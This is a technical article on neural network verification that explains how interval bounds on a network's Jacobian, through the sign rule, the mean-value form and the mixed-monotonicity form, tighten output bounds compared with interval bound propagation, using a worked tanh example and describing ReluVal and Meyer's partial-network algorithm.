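# Interval bounds on a neural network's Jacobian and how they tighten bounds on its output

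## Reachable sets, interval arithmetic and the Jacobian of a network

An interval Jacobian of a neural network is a matrix of intervals that contains every partial derivative of the network at every input in a given box, which is a set where each input coordinate ranges over its own interval. Since a partial derivative measures how fast one output changes as one input changes, an interval Jacobian limits how far the outputs can move while the inputs stay inside the box. Engineers use it to bound a network's outputs and to prove that an output never falls as a particular input rises.

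Such bounds are used in the formal verification of neural networks. Testing covers finitely many inputs, and a network that does well on all of them can still fail on another, as Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) point out in their survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*. Verification aims to prove that whenever the input lies in a set X, the output lies in a set Y. For example, X might contain all images that differ from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel, and Y all outputs that give the photograph its correct label.

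### Networks, reachable sets and over-approximations

A feedforward network passes a vector of numbers through a fixed sequence of layers. Layer i multiplies its input x(i−1) by a weight matrix W(i) and adds a bias vector b(i), which gives the layer's pre-activations:

z(i) = W(i)·x(i−1) + b(i)

Layer i then applies an activation function σ to each pre-activation separately, so that x(i) = σ(z(i)). The number in parentheses is the layer index, with x(0) as the input. The last layer, L, usually has no activation, so the output is y = z(L). Two common activations are ReLU, which returns max(0, z), and the hyperbolic tangent tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. Training fixes the weights and biases before verification starts.

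The reachable set consists of all outputs a network can produce from a given set of inputs. Computing it exactly is rarely practical. For ReLU networks, the exact verification problem is NP-complete, and Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, noted that the exact solver Reluplex could take several hours on one example for a network of 300 neurons. Most methods therefore compute an over-approximation, a simpler set (usually a box) that contains the reachable set. Such a bound is sound if it excludes no output the network can produce from those inputs.

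A very small network will serve as the running example. It has one input x between 0 and 1, two tanh neurons with weights 1 and 1/2, no biases, and an output that subtracts the second neuron from the first:

y = tanh(x) − tanh(x/2), with x in [0, 1]

The output rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 0.299 at x = 1, so the reachable set is the interval [0, 0.299]. Suppose someone wants to prove that y never falls below −0.1. The over-approximation [−0.05, 0.4] proves it, because it contains the reachable set and lies entirely above −0.1. The over-approximation [−0.462, 0.762] is also sound, but it doesn't settle the question, because the part below −0.1 might contain real outputs or might be slack. A verifier using it must return "unknown", as Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, a paper on neural decoders for wireless images.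 A sound verifier with loose bounds can therefore fail to prove a true property, though it will never accept a false one.

### Interval arithmetic and interval bound propagation

Interval arithmetic extends the ordinary operations to intervals so that the result contains every value the operation can produce:

- [a, b] + [p, q] = [a + p, b + q]
- [a, b] − [p, q] = [a − q, b − p]
- [a, b] · [p, q] runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products ap, aq, bp and bq

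Multiplying an interval by a fixed number scales its endpoints, and a negative number also swaps them. For an affine map Wx + b, the formulation that takes the least computation describes the input box by its centre μ and its radius r (half its width in each coordinate). The output box has centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. An increasing activation σ, such as ReLU or tanh, maps the interval [l, u] to [σ(l), σ(u)].

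Interval bound propagation (IBP) applies these two rules layer by layer until it reaches the output. According to Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, this takes about as much computation as two ordinary evaluations of the network. In the running example, the pre-activations range over [0, 1] and [0, 0.5], and the activations over [0, 0.762] and [0, 0.462]. The final subtraction gives [−0.462, 0.762], which is about four times as wide as the true range. Reaching the lower end would require the same x to be 0 in the first neuron and 1 in the second.

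This widening, called dependency loss, occurs because interval arithmetic treats repeated occurrences of one quantity as independent. If h lies in [0, 1], then h − h is 0, but the subtraction rule returns [−1, 1]. When each variable occurs only once, the rules give the exact range, so the bounds on each output coordinate of a single affine layer are exact. The bounds can become loose when the next layer combines those coordinates, because a box doesn't capture which of their values occur together.

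Dependency loss also makes interval bounds depend on how an expression is bracketed. For d in [0, 1], the expressions d·(1 − 1) and d·1 − d·1 are algebraically equal, but interval arithmetic returns 0 for the first and [−1, 1] for the second. Gowal and colleagues use this in the last layer of a classifier. Suppose two class scores are h + 1 and h, with h anywhere in [0, 5]. Their intervals are [1, 6] and [0, 5], which overlap, so comparing them cannot rule out that the second score is higher. If the verifier first multiplies the last weight matrix by the vector that subtracts one score from the other, h cancels and the second score is always exactly 1 lower.

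How much this loss matters depends on the case. In the wireless system that Le and colleagues study, one unknown phase rotation affects all received symbols, but a box with a separate interval for each symbol does not capture this shared dependence. When Le and colleagues instead passed the two coordinates of the rotation to the verifier, the median certified bound on the reconstruction error fell by up to 41%, from 0.46 to 0.27 for the largest model.

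*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that if a ReLU network sends several inputs to the same output value, the smallest box around those inputs always contains a smaller box for which interval analysis still includes that value. For example, the absolute value, written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), is 1 at both −1 and 1. On the smaller box [−0.5, 0.5] its true maximum is 0.5, but IBP still gives [0, 1]. Training can offset much of this looseness. Gowal and colleagues trained networks to keep their IBP bounds tight and, on handwritten digits with perturbations of 0.3, cut the best verified error rate from 19.32% to 8.05%. This doesn't help with a network that someone else has already trained for accuracy alone.

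### Linear bound propagation

Linear bound propagation keeps some of the dependence on the input that boxes discard. CROWN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, encloses each activation between two straight lines that are valid over that neuron's pre-activation interval [l, u]. For a ReLU with l < 0 < u, the upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u), and the lower line is αz for some slope α between 0 and 1. CROWN works backwards from the output, replacing each activation with its upper or lower line according to the sign of its coefficient, until the output lies between two linear functions of the input. The extremes of a linear function over a box have a simple formula. CROWN combines terms in the same input before taking these extremes, so much of the cancellation survives. In the running example, with tangents at the midpoints of the two pre-activation intervals, the linear bounds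 give [−0.010, 0.393], which proves that y stays above −0.1.

Current verifiers add optimisation and search to this step. α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 round of the field's annual competition, tunes the slopes α by gradient ascent and adds cutting planes, extra linear constraints that tighten the relaxation. If the result is still inconclusive, it uses branch and bound, which splits the problem into smaller cases, bounds each one, and keeps the worst bound. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a GPU can process tens of thousands of these cases at the same time. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended the splitting from ReLU to functions such as tanh, GeLU and sine. On one network with sine activations, this raised the share of instances verified from 4% to 60%.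 *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much these additions help together. α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 properties. SuperSimple, a deliberately plain baseline that uses CROWN and optimised slopes but no splitting, proved 544, though it ran without a GPU and its count covers 17 benchmarks, compared with 24 for α,β-CROWN.

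*The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes Luna, a C++ bound propagator that still uses IBP. Luna runs IBP first to find the unstable neurons, the ReLU neurons whose input can be negative or positive on the box, before it starts the backward passes. LeCates and Wu note that Luna and other leading tools compute in floating-point arithmetic, so their bounds are sound only up to rounding error.

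### The Jacobian as a product

The chain rule gives the Jacobian of a network directly from its weights. A small change in the input of layer i passes through W(i), and the activation then multiplies each coordinate of the change by the slope σ′(z) of that neuron. Write the slopes of layer i along the diagonal of a matrix D(i), with zeros elsewhere. The Jacobian at an input x is then

J(x) = W(L)·D(L−1)·W(L−1)···D(1)·W(1)

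Some authors put an activation after the last layer as well, which adds a factor D(L) at the front.

Only the diagonal matrices depend on x. Each entry of a single layer's Jacobian is one slope times one fixed weight, and *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) uses this to turn bounds on the slope into bounds on the entry. For the whole network, the method replaces each slope with an activation-derivative interval, which contains that neuron's slope over all its possible inputs, and multiplies the matrices using interval arithmetic. At any x in the box, the true slopes lie in their intervals, so the true Jacobian lies in the resulting interval matrix. *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* (2026) proves this for differentiable activations, and also proves that the construction is inclusion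 isotonic, meaning that an input box inside the original never gives a wider enclosure.

Bounds on the Jacobian have to be computed in a fixed order because a neuron's slope depends on its pre-activation. A forward pass, using IBP or a tighter method, first bounds every pre-activation. These bounds determine the slope intervals, which are then multiplied with the weight matrices to bound the Jacobian. Any looseness in the pre-activation bounds carries through to the end. For example, if a ReLU's input never falls below 0.2 but its computed range is [−0.1, 4], the slope interval is [0, 1] instead of the exact value 1, and every entry of the product that involves this neuron may widen.

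### Bounds on the slope of an activation

The ideal activation-derivative interval runs from the activation's smallest slope to its largest over the pre-activation interval [l, u], as defined in *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (2026), which certifies networks that map functions to functions. For ReLU, the slope is 0 if u < 0 and 1 if l > 0; otherwise, the interval is [0, 1]. The slope of tanh is 1 − tanh²(z), which peaks at 1 when z = 0 and falls symmetrically on both sides. Its minimum over [l, u] is therefore the slope at the endpoint farther from zero. Its maximum is 1 if [l, u] contains zero, and otherwise the slope at the endpoint nearer zero.

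Meyer (2021), in *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity*, gives one rule for bounding the slope of almost all activations in use over an input interval [l, u]. The rule applies if the slope function falls to a global minimum, rises to a global maximum, then falls again, though the first or last stretch may be missing. The lower bound is the slope at the global minimiser if [l, u] contains it, and otherwise the smaller of the slopes at l and u. The endpoints suffice when the interval misses the minimiser because the slope function has no other dip. The upper bound follows the same pattern, with the global maximiser and the larger of the endpoint slopes. To add an activation, a user has to supply only the function, its derivative, and the locations of the derivative's global minimum and maximum.

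SiLU, defined as z/(1 + e^(−z)), shows why the two locations matter. It is not monotone, since it falls slightly below zero for negative inputs before it rises. Its slope is smallest at z = −2.3994 (about −0.100) and largest at z = 2.3994 (about 1.100). Over the pre-activation interval [−3, 1], the slopes at the endpoints are −0.088 and 0.928. An interval built from these two values is unsound because it misses the lower slopes near z = −2.3994. Meyer's rule returns [−0.100, 0.928] because −2.3994 lies inside [−3, 1]. Of the activations he found in the literature, only the binary step and the Gaussian fall outside the rule, and the Gaussian fits if its sign is changed.

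### Kinks and the Clarke Jacobian

ReLU has no derivative at 0, so a ReLU network can lack a Jacobian wherever some neuron switches on or off. The Clarke Jacobian generalises the derivative to such points. At a point x, it is the convex hull (the set of all weighted averages) of the limits of ordinary Jacobians along sequences of differentiable points that approach x. For a single ReLU at 0, the slope is 0 on the left and 1 on the right, so the Clarke Jacobian is the interval [0, 1].

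The slope interval of an unstable neuron is also [0, 1], so it covers the kink without special treatment. The interval Jacobian likewise covers the kinks of the whole network. At nearby points where no neuron is exactly at its kink, every slope is 0 or 1 and lies in its interval, so the ordinary Jacobian lies in the interval Jacobian. Limits and averages of matrices in the interval Jacobian also lie in it.

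Using a single slope for ReLU at its kink, instead of the interval [0, 1], can give a wrong derivative. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) gives the example of 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals x everywhere and so has derivative 1. The machine-learning library PyTorch takes the slope of ReLU at 0 to be 0, so its automatic differentiation returns 2 at x = 0. With intervals, the same calculation gives 2 − [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [0, 2], which is loose but contains the correct derivative. PyTorch's wrong value arises because two neurons switch at the same input. Jordan and Dimakis prove that ReLU networks with such coincidences form a set of measure zero. For all others, the chain rule yields exactly the Clarke Jacobian if each slope at a kink may take any value in [0, 1].

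### Multiplying the intervals

The last stage needs only the endpoint rules from above. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) uses the same rules to bound a model's gradients with respect to its input, with one interval pass forwards and one backwards. The rules do not specify how to group the factors when multiplying several matrices. Unlike an ordinary matrix product, an interval product can depend on the grouping, for the same reason that d·(1 − 1) and d·1 − d·1 differ in interval arithmetic.

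Multiplying the layers from the input side gives tighter interval bounds on the Jacobian for some networks, and multiplying from the output side gives tighter bounds for others. Consider a ReLU network in which one unstable neuron, with slope in [0, 1], feeds two always-on neurons, each with weight 1, and the output is the difference between them. The true derivative is 0. Multiplying from the input side gives the column ([0, 1], [0, 1]), and subtracting its entries gives [−1, 1]. Multiplying from the output side cancels the weights of the last two layers first, which gives 0. If two always-on neurons instead feed an unstable one with opposite signs, the input side gives 0 and the output side gives [−1, 1].

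Meyer's algorithm starts at the input and multiplies by one layer at a time. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) starts from W(L) and works back towards the input, using linear bounds instead of plain intervals for the difficult steps. Two earlier methods, Fast-Lip and its improved version RecurJac, also bound the product recursively, but less tightly.

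With a single hidden layer the order makes no difference, because each slope occurs only once in any entry of the Jacobian. The running example is such a network, and yet its interval Jacobian is loose. Over x in [0, 1] the slope of the first neuron lies in [0.420, 1]. The slope of the second lies in [0.786, 1], and its weight of 1/2 turns this into [0.393, 0.5]. The subtraction gives

[0.420 − 0.5, 1 − 0.393] = [−0.080, 0.607]

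The true derivative is 1/cosh²(x) − 1/(1 + cosh(x)). It is positive wherever cosh(x) is below the golden ratio, about 1.618, and cosh(x) reaches at most 1.543 on the box, at x = 1. The derivative falls from 0.5 to 0.027 over the box. The enclosure includes negative values because it combines the first neuron's slope at x = 1 with the second neuron's slope at x = 0, which cannot occur together. A smaller box reduces this mismatch. On [0, 0.5] the same calculation gives [0.286, 0.530], which proves that the output rises there. On the full box the enclosure does not determine the sign, and any output bound derived from this Jacobian has to allow for a derivative as low as −0.080.

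## Turning a derivative bound into an output bound

To turn an interval Jacobian into an output bound, a verifier must also evaluate the network at one or more points in the box. The methods below differ mainly in which points they evaluate and how they handle a derivative whose sign is uncertain.

### When the derivative keeps its sign

If the interval for the derivative of an output with respect to input j contains no negative values, the output never falls as input j rises with the other inputs held fixed. Its minimum is then at the lower end of input j's range and its maximum at the upper end. If the interval contains no positive values, the minimum is at the upper end and the maximum at the lower end. When all the derivatives of an output have known signs, evaluating the network at two opposite corners of the input box gives the output's exact range.

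*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example. A network receives the distance x of an intruding aircraft, between 4 and 6, and its approach angle y, between 1 and 5. Two hidden ReLU neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output, a steering angle, is the first minus the second. The goal is to prove that the steering angle stays below 20. IBP bounds the neurons by [11, 27] and [5, 11], and therefore the output by [0, 22], which is too loose to prove this. Both neurons are active for every input in this range, so the interval Jacobian is exactly (1, 2). Since both derivatives are positive, the output ranges from 6 at (4, 1) to 16 at (6, 5), which proves that the angle stays below 20.

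The sign rule works for one output at a time. A property that compares two outputs needs the sign of the derivative of their difference, and that sign can change even when both outputs are increasing. For example, tanh(x) and tanh(x/2) both increase on [0, 3], but their difference rises to 0.300 near x = 1.06 and then falls to 0.090 at x = 3.

### ReluVal

Wang and colleagues built the sign rule into ReluVal, a verifier for ReLU networks that repeatedly splits the input box. ReluVal first runs a forward pass that bounds each neuron below and above by linear expressions in the network's inputs, using constant bounds instead where an unstable neuron makes an expression invalid. It then computes the interval Jacobian, starting from the last layer.

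If the output bound doesn't settle the property, ReluVal tests the midpoint of the box for a violation and then cuts the box in half along one input. It uses the derivative intervals in two ways:

- **Fixing inputs.** If a derivative keeps its sign, ReluVal replaces that input's range with its two end values and never has to split it.
- **Choosing the split.** For each other input, it multiplies the largest absolute derivative by the width of the input's range. This product, called the smear value, estimates how far the input can move the output, and ReluVal splits the input with the largest one.

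For example, an input of width 0.1 with derivative in [−3, 1] has a smear value of 0.3, while one of width 1 with derivative in [0, 0.5] has a smear value of 0.5, so the second is split first. The published pseudocode uses only the upper end of the derivative interval, which would give the first input a value of 0.1. This kind of error can slow the search but can't make the result unsound, because the bounds are valid for any sequence of splits.

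The main test was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that produce collision-avoidance advice for unmanned aircraft. Each has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. ReluVal was faster than the exact solver Reluplex on all 15 properties, with a reported average speed-up of 200 times. The speed-up varied widely. ReluVal took 117,243 seconds on one property, compared with 123,420 for Reluplex, and 0.104 seconds on another, compared with 2,556. It also took about four hours to prove a property that Reluplex had not settled after more than five days.

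The derivatives helped most in choosing the splits. Compared with splitting the inputs in a fixed order, smear values cut the running time by up to 96%, although they made the tree of splits only 11% shallower on average. Removing one level from a full tree halves the number of boxes, so a small reduction in depth can save a lot of time. The sign rule cut the running time by 17% and the average depth by 0.5%. Its gain was probably smaller because a wide box has many unstable neurons, so few derivative intervals exclude zero. ReluVal doesn't apply the sign rule to an input whose derivative interval contains zero, even if the lower bound is only slightly negative. The next two methods use these intervals as well.

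### The mean-value form

The mean-value form evaluates the network at one point c of the box X and adds the largest change that the derivatives allow:

f(x) ∈ f(c) + [J]·(X − c), for every x in X

Here [J] is the interval Jacobian over X. If c is the midpoint, the range of each input's distance from c is symmetric about zero, and the bound on output i simplifies to

f_i(c) ± Σ_j |J_ij|·r_j

where |J_ij| is the largest absolute value in the interval for that derivative and r_j is half the width of input j's range. *On the evaluation of rational functions in interval arithmetic* (1981) credits the form to Ramon Moore, a founder of interval analysis. In control engineering it also goes by the name "Jacobian-based inclusion function", which Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems*, use.

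For a differentiable function with one input and one output, the form follows from the mean value theorem, by which f(x) − f(c) equals the derivative at some point between c and x, multiplied by x − c. With several outputs, each may need a different intermediate point. In *Interval analysis*, Alefeld and Mayer (2000) avoid this by averaging the Jacobian along the straight line from c to x. The average matrix multiplied by x − c equals f(x) − f(c), and an average of matrices in [J] also lies in [J].

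ReLU networks have kinks, where this argument doesn't apply directly, but a simple calculation with differences covers them. Let z and z′ be the pre-activations of one neuron at the inputs x and c. Then

σ(z) − σ(z′) = s·(z − z′)

for some number s in the neuron's activation-derivative interval. This holds even if a ReLU's kink lies between z and z′, because s is then between 0 and 1. The biases cancel when the two evaluations are subtracted, so each layer only multiplies the difference by its weights and then by these numbers. Carried through the whole network, this gives

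f(x) − f(c) = W(L)·S(L−1)·W(L−1)···S(1)·W(1)·(x − c)

where each S is a diagonal matrix of the numbers s. Every s lies in the corresponding slope interval, so the matrix product lies in the interval Jacobian, and the mean-value form follows. No step requires a derivative to exist.

Some methods bound the Jacobian without multiplying slope intervals, and their bounds may hold only where the network is differentiable. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) handles this case. A straight line between two inputs crosses finitely many kinks, so one can apply the mean value theorem between neighbouring kinks and add up the changes. If the line runs along a kink, one can shift it slightly, and the bound extends to the original line by continuity. Bounds on the Clarke Jacobian also suffice, and *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) describes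 the chain rule for Clarke gradients as crucial for proving several existing methods sound.

### The mixed-monotonicity form

The mixed-monotonicity form extends the sign rule to derivatives whose sign is uncertain. Like the sign rule, it evaluates the network at two opposite corners, but it then widens the result by a correction. Meyer states it for every Lipschitz-continuous function (one whose rate of change is bounded) and applies it to both partial and whole networks.

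Take one output f. Let input j range over [p_j, q_j], with width w_j, and let its derivative lie in [a_j, b_j]. Choose two corners s and t and a number α_j for each input as follows:

- If the midpoint of [a_j, b_j] is zero or positive, set s_j = p_j, t_j = q_j and α_j = min(0, a_j).
- If the midpoint is negative, set s_j = q_j, t_j = p_j and α_j = max(0, b_j).

Then every x in the box satisfies

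f(s) − e ≤ f(x) ≤ f(t) + e, where e = Σ_j |α_j|·w_j

If the derivative interval is mostly positive, s takes the low end of the input's range and t takes the high end. α_j measures how much of the derivative interval has the "wrong" sign, and it is 0 when the sign is certain. If all the signs are certain, e = 0 and the bound is exact.

The proof subtracts a linear function that removes the wrong-signed part. Define

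g(x) = f(x) − Σ_j α_j·x_j

The derivative of g with respect to input j is that of f minus α_j. In the first case α_j is at most a_j, so this derivative is never negative. In the second case α_j is at least b_j, so it is never positive. The sign rule therefore applies to g, which takes its minimum at s and its maximum at t. For the lower bound, g(x) ≥ g(s) rearranges to

f(x) ≥ f(s) + Σ_j α_j·(x_j − s_j)

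In the first case α_j is zero or negative and x_j − s_j lies between 0 and w_j. In the second case both signs are reversed. Either way the term is at least −|α_j|·w_j, so the sum is at least −e. The upper bound follows in the same way from g(x) ≤ g(t). The proof also holds for ReLU networks because the calculation with differences bounds the change in f along each input without using derivatives.

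Yang, Mickelin and Ozay (2018) introduced the idea of offsetting uncertain derivatives with linear terms in *On sufficient conditions for mixed monotonicity*. They call a function f mixed monotone if it has a "decomposition function" g(x, y) that increases in x, decreases in y and equals f when x = y. Evaluating g at the two extreme corners bounds f from both sides. They prove that every differentiable function with bounded partial derivatives has a decomposition function, so we can infer little about the bound's tightness from the property alone. For example, the constant function f(x) = 1 has the decomposition functions 1 and x/y for positive inputs. On the interval [1, 2], the first gives the exact value 1 and the second gives [0.5, 2]. They also note that their construction requires bounds on f's derivatives, which are not always easier to find than bounds on f itself.

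### The two forms compared

In the running example, y = tanh(x) − tanh(x/2) on [0, 1], the derivative lies in [−0.080, 0.607]. The value at the midpoint 0.5 is 0.217, and the mean-value form gives

0.217 ± 0.607·0.5 = [−0.086, 0.521]

For the mixed-monotonicity form, the midpoint of the derivative interval is positive, so s = 0, t = 1 and the correction is 0.080. The network's values at these two points are 0 and 0.299, which gives

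[0 − 0.080, 0.299 + 0.080] = [−0.080, 0.380]

after rounding the unrounded endpoints. Either bound proves that y stays above −0.1, which IBP could not prove.

The mixed-monotonicity form is tighter here because the derivative is almost certainly positive, but it can be looser in other cases. For example, suppose a constant function's derivative is known only to lie in [−1, 1], on an input interval of width w. The mean-value form allows a change of w/2 in each direction from the value at the midpoint, so its width is w. The mixed-monotonicity form adds a correction of w at each end, so its width is 2w. More generally, with one input and a derivative interval [a, b] where a ≤ 0 and |a| ≤ b, the mean-value form has width b·w and the mixed-monotonicity form has width (m + 2|a|)·w, where m is the average slope from one end of the input interval to the other. In the running example, m + 2|a| is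 0.460 and b is 0.607.

Both bounds contain the reachable set, so their intersection does too. A verifier can compute both from the same interval Jacobian. The mean-value form needs one evaluation of the network for all outputs. The mixed-monotonicity form may need two evaluations for each output, because different outputs can require different corners.

The two forms are more closely related than they look. The lower bound of the mixed-monotonicity form is the lower bound of the mean-value form with c at the corner s, and its upper bound is the one with c at t. This raises the question of which centre gives the best bound. *Hybridization of interval methods and evolutionary algorithms for solving difficult optimization problems* (2020) describes an answer that Baumann found in 1988: use one centre for the lower bound and another for the upper. With one input in [p, q] and a < 0 < b, the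 best centre for the lower bound is

c = (b·p − a·q)/(b − a)

To the left of this point, the lower bound is f(c) + a·(q − c), which never decreases as c increases, because the slope of f is at least a. To the right, it is f(c) − b·(c − p), which never increases as c increases, because the slope is at most b. The lower bound is therefore greatest at this point. The same argument works for each input separately, so Baumann's centres are never worse than the midpoint or the corners. In the running example, the centres are 0.117 and 0.883, which give the output bounds [−0.013, 0.364].

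| Method | Output bound on [0, 1] | Width |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | [−0.462, 0.762] | 1.224 |
| Mean-value form, centre 0.5 | [−0.086, 0.521] | 0.607 |
| Mixed-monotonicity form | [−0.080, 0.380] | 0.460 |
| Linear bound propagation | [−0.010, 0.393] | 0.403 |
| Mean-value form, Baumann's centres | [−0.013, 0.364] | 0.377 |
| Exact range | [0, 0.299] | 0.299 |

Splitting the box tightens the output bound further because each half has a narrower derivative interval. On [0, 0.5] the derivative is positive, so the sign rule gives the exact range, [0, 0.217]. On [0.5, 1] the derivative lies in [−0.050, 0.393], and the mixed-monotonicity form gives [0.192, 0.325]. Together, these ranges show that y lies in [0, 0.325], where the lower end is now exact.

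A variant that needs less computation splits the box only to bound the derivative and keeps a single evaluation at the centre. *Tractable higher-order under-approximating AE extensions for non-linear systems* (2021) recommends this when the derivative varies a lot over the box. The method bounds the derivative on each piece in turn, moving outward from the centre, and adds up the changes. With one piece on each side of 0.5, the running example's mean-value bound shrinks from [−0.086, 0.521] to [−0.048, 0.414].

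### How fast the bounds tighten as the box shrinks

A common way to compare such methods is to measure how the excess width (the width of the bound minus the width of the exact range) changes as the box gets smaller. A method has linear convergence if the excess is at most a constant times the width w of the box, and quadratic convergence if it is at most a constant times w². IBP converges linearly in general. The mean-value form converges quadratically for networks with smooth activations, such as tanh.

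In the running example, the excess width of IBP on [0, 1] is 0.924. On boxes with the same centre and half and a quarter of the width, it falls to 0.468 and 0.235, so it roughly halves each time. The excess width of the mean-value form falls from 0.307 to 0.096 and then 0.025, and the ratio between successive values approaches a quarter.

The mean-value form puts interval arithmetic's looseness into the derivative, then multiplies the derivative by the distance from the centre. Take one input whose interval has width w and whose derivative lies in [a, b]. If a is positive, the exact range has width at least a·w and the bound has width b·w, so the excess is at most (b − a)·w. If [a, b] contains zero, the whole bound is no wider than this. In a smooth network, b − a also shrinks in proportion to w, because a smaller box narrows the range of each neuron's slope, so the excess is at most a constant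 multiple of w². The mixed-monotonicity form has the same limit, since its correction appears at both ends and |α| is at most half of b − a. Its excess drops to zero once the box is small enough for the derivative's sign to be certain.

This difference affects how many boxes a method needs when it splits the input box. For ReluVal's setting, Wang and colleagues prove that cutting each input's range into N equal parts leaves an excess of at most a constant divided by N. To reduce the excess by a factor of 100, a linear method may need 100 parts per input, whereas a quadratic one needs about 10. With five inputs, that means 10 billion boxes for the linear method and 100,000 for the quadratic one.

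Quadratic convergence is less useful near a stationary point, where the derivative is zero. The exact range there also shrinks quadratically, so the bound can stay too wide by a fixed factor. One example is x − x², a function that Alefeld and Mayer use. On the interval from 1/2 − r to 1/2 + r, its exact range has width r², the mean-value form gives width 4r², and plain interval evaluation gives 4r. The mean-value form is much tighter than plain evaluation for small r, but it is still four times too wide however small r is. *Taylor forms* (Neumaier, 2002) explains that this slows down searches for a minimum, because the bounds on many small boxes around the minimum are too wide for the search to discard those boxes.

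Convergence also doesn't guarantee tight bounds on large boxes. Neumaier warns that forms built around a centre can be worse there than plain interval evaluation, as happens in the running example. On [0, 10], both derivative-based forms give roughly [−5, 5], because they are computed as if the output could change at its steepest rate across the whole interval. IBP gives [−1, 1], since tanh always stays in that range. A verifier that already runs IBP to find the slope intervals can intersect the IBP output bound with the others for negligible extra computation.

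### Why a ReLU kink slows convergence

Quadratic convergence depends on the derivative interval getting narrower as the box shrinks. *On the evaluation of rational functions in interval arithmetic* states this condition, which an unstable ReLU violates. While the kink is inside the box, the neuron's slope interval is [0, 1], however small the box is. The interval Jacobian then keeps a fixed width, and the excess shrinks only in proportion to w.

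The absolute value, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), is an example of this on the interval [−r, r]. Its derivative interval is [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1] for every r. The exact range is [0, r], while the mean-value form gives [−r, r], the mixed-monotonicity form gives [−r, 3r], and IBP gives [0, 2r]. Halving r halves the excess width of all three, so the derivative-based forms converge no faster than IBP here. The mean-value form is still useful, because intersecting its interval with the IBP interval gives exactly [0, r].

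ReLU networks are easier to bound than smooth ones on boxes that no kink passes through. If every neuron stays on or stays off throughout the box and the forward pass detects this, each slope is a single number, so the interval Jacobian is a single matrix. The network is then a linear function plus a constant on that box, and both forms give the exact range of each output. The bounds can be loose only on boxes that a kink passes through or where the forward pass fails to rule one out.

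Splitting the input range at a neuron's kink removes the problem for that neuron. If the absolute value is split at 0, one neuron is on and the other is off in each half, so the bounds on [−r, 0] and [0, r] are exact. The kink is still on the edge of each half, but the calculation with differences allows a slope of exactly 1 whenever a ReLU's input is never negative, and ReluVal uses the same rule. In a deeper network, a kink usually runs diagonally or in a bent line across the input box, so halving the range of one input can't split the box along the kink.

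## Mixed monotonicity applied to every partial network

The mixed-monotonicity form bounds any function whose derivatives lie in known intervals, so it works on part of a network as well as the whole. A partial network is a run of consecutive layers, k to l, that maps the output of layer k−1 to the output of layer l. A verifier can bound a network in one step, one layer at a time, or in runs of several layers. The tightest choice depends on the network and the input box, and nobody can tell in advance which it will be. Meyer's algorithm avoids the choice by bounding every partial network and intersecting the results at each layer.

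### The algorithm, layer by layer

The algorithm starts from the input box and works through the layers l = 1 to L. At each layer it takes four steps:

1. **Bound the slopes.** Interval arithmetic turns the box for layer l−1 into an interval for each pre-activation of layer l. The slope rule described earlier then gives the activation-derivative intervals.
2. **Extend the Jacobians.** For each k from 1 to l, the algorithm takes the interval Jacobian of layers k to l−1 and multiplies it by W(l) and by the new slope intervals. The result is the interval Jacobian of layers k to l. When k = l there are no earlier layers, so the multiplication starts from the identity matrix.
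3. **Bound the outputs.** The algorithm applies the mixed-monotonicity form to each partial network k to l, using its interval Jacobian and the box already found for layer k−1. This gives l boxes for the output of layer l.
4. **Intersect.** The intersection of these boxes becomes the box for layer l, which step 1 uses for the next layer.

The intersection at layer L is the output bound. Soundness follows by induction, because each layer's box is sound if all the earlier ones are.

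The running example, y = tanh(x) − tanh(x/2) on [0, 1], has two layers and three partial networks. Both derivatives are positive at layer 1, so the form gives the exact ranges of the two neurons, [0, 0.762] and [0, 0.462]. Layer 2 has no activation, so its slope is 1 and its Jacobian is (1, −1). The form gives [−0.462, 0.762] for layer 2 alone, the same as IBP. For layers 1 and 2 together, it uses the derivative interval [−0.080, 0.607] and gives [−0.080, 0.380]. The second output interval lies inside the first, so the algorithm returns the second.

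In a deeper network, the intersection also tightens the bounds at later layers. A smaller box at layer l narrows the slope intervals at layer l+1, which narrows the Jacobian intervals of every partial network that contains layer l+1.

### The number of partial networks and the cost

A network with L layers has L(L+1)/2 partial networks, since one ends at layer 1, two end at layer 2, and so on. A seven-layer network has 28 partial networks and can be cut into consecutive pieces in 64 ways, because each of the six boundaries between layers may or may not be a cut. The algorithm covers all 64 decompositions with 28 partial networks because different decompositions share pieces.

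Meyer gives the complexity as O(L²), counting uses of the mixed-monotonicity form. His running times follow this count closely. On networks with 3, 5 and 7 layers, which have 6, 15 and 28 partial networks, the algorithm took 15, 36 and 69 seconds on average, or about 2.5 seconds per partial network. Each use takes a lot of computation because every output may need its own two corners. A partial network that ends in a layer of 256 neurons can therefore need 512 evaluations.

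He names this running time as the method's main limitation. A verifier that splits the input box has to repeat the whole computation on every piece, so a slow bounding step limits how many pieces it can process in the time available.

### Why no single decomposition is always best

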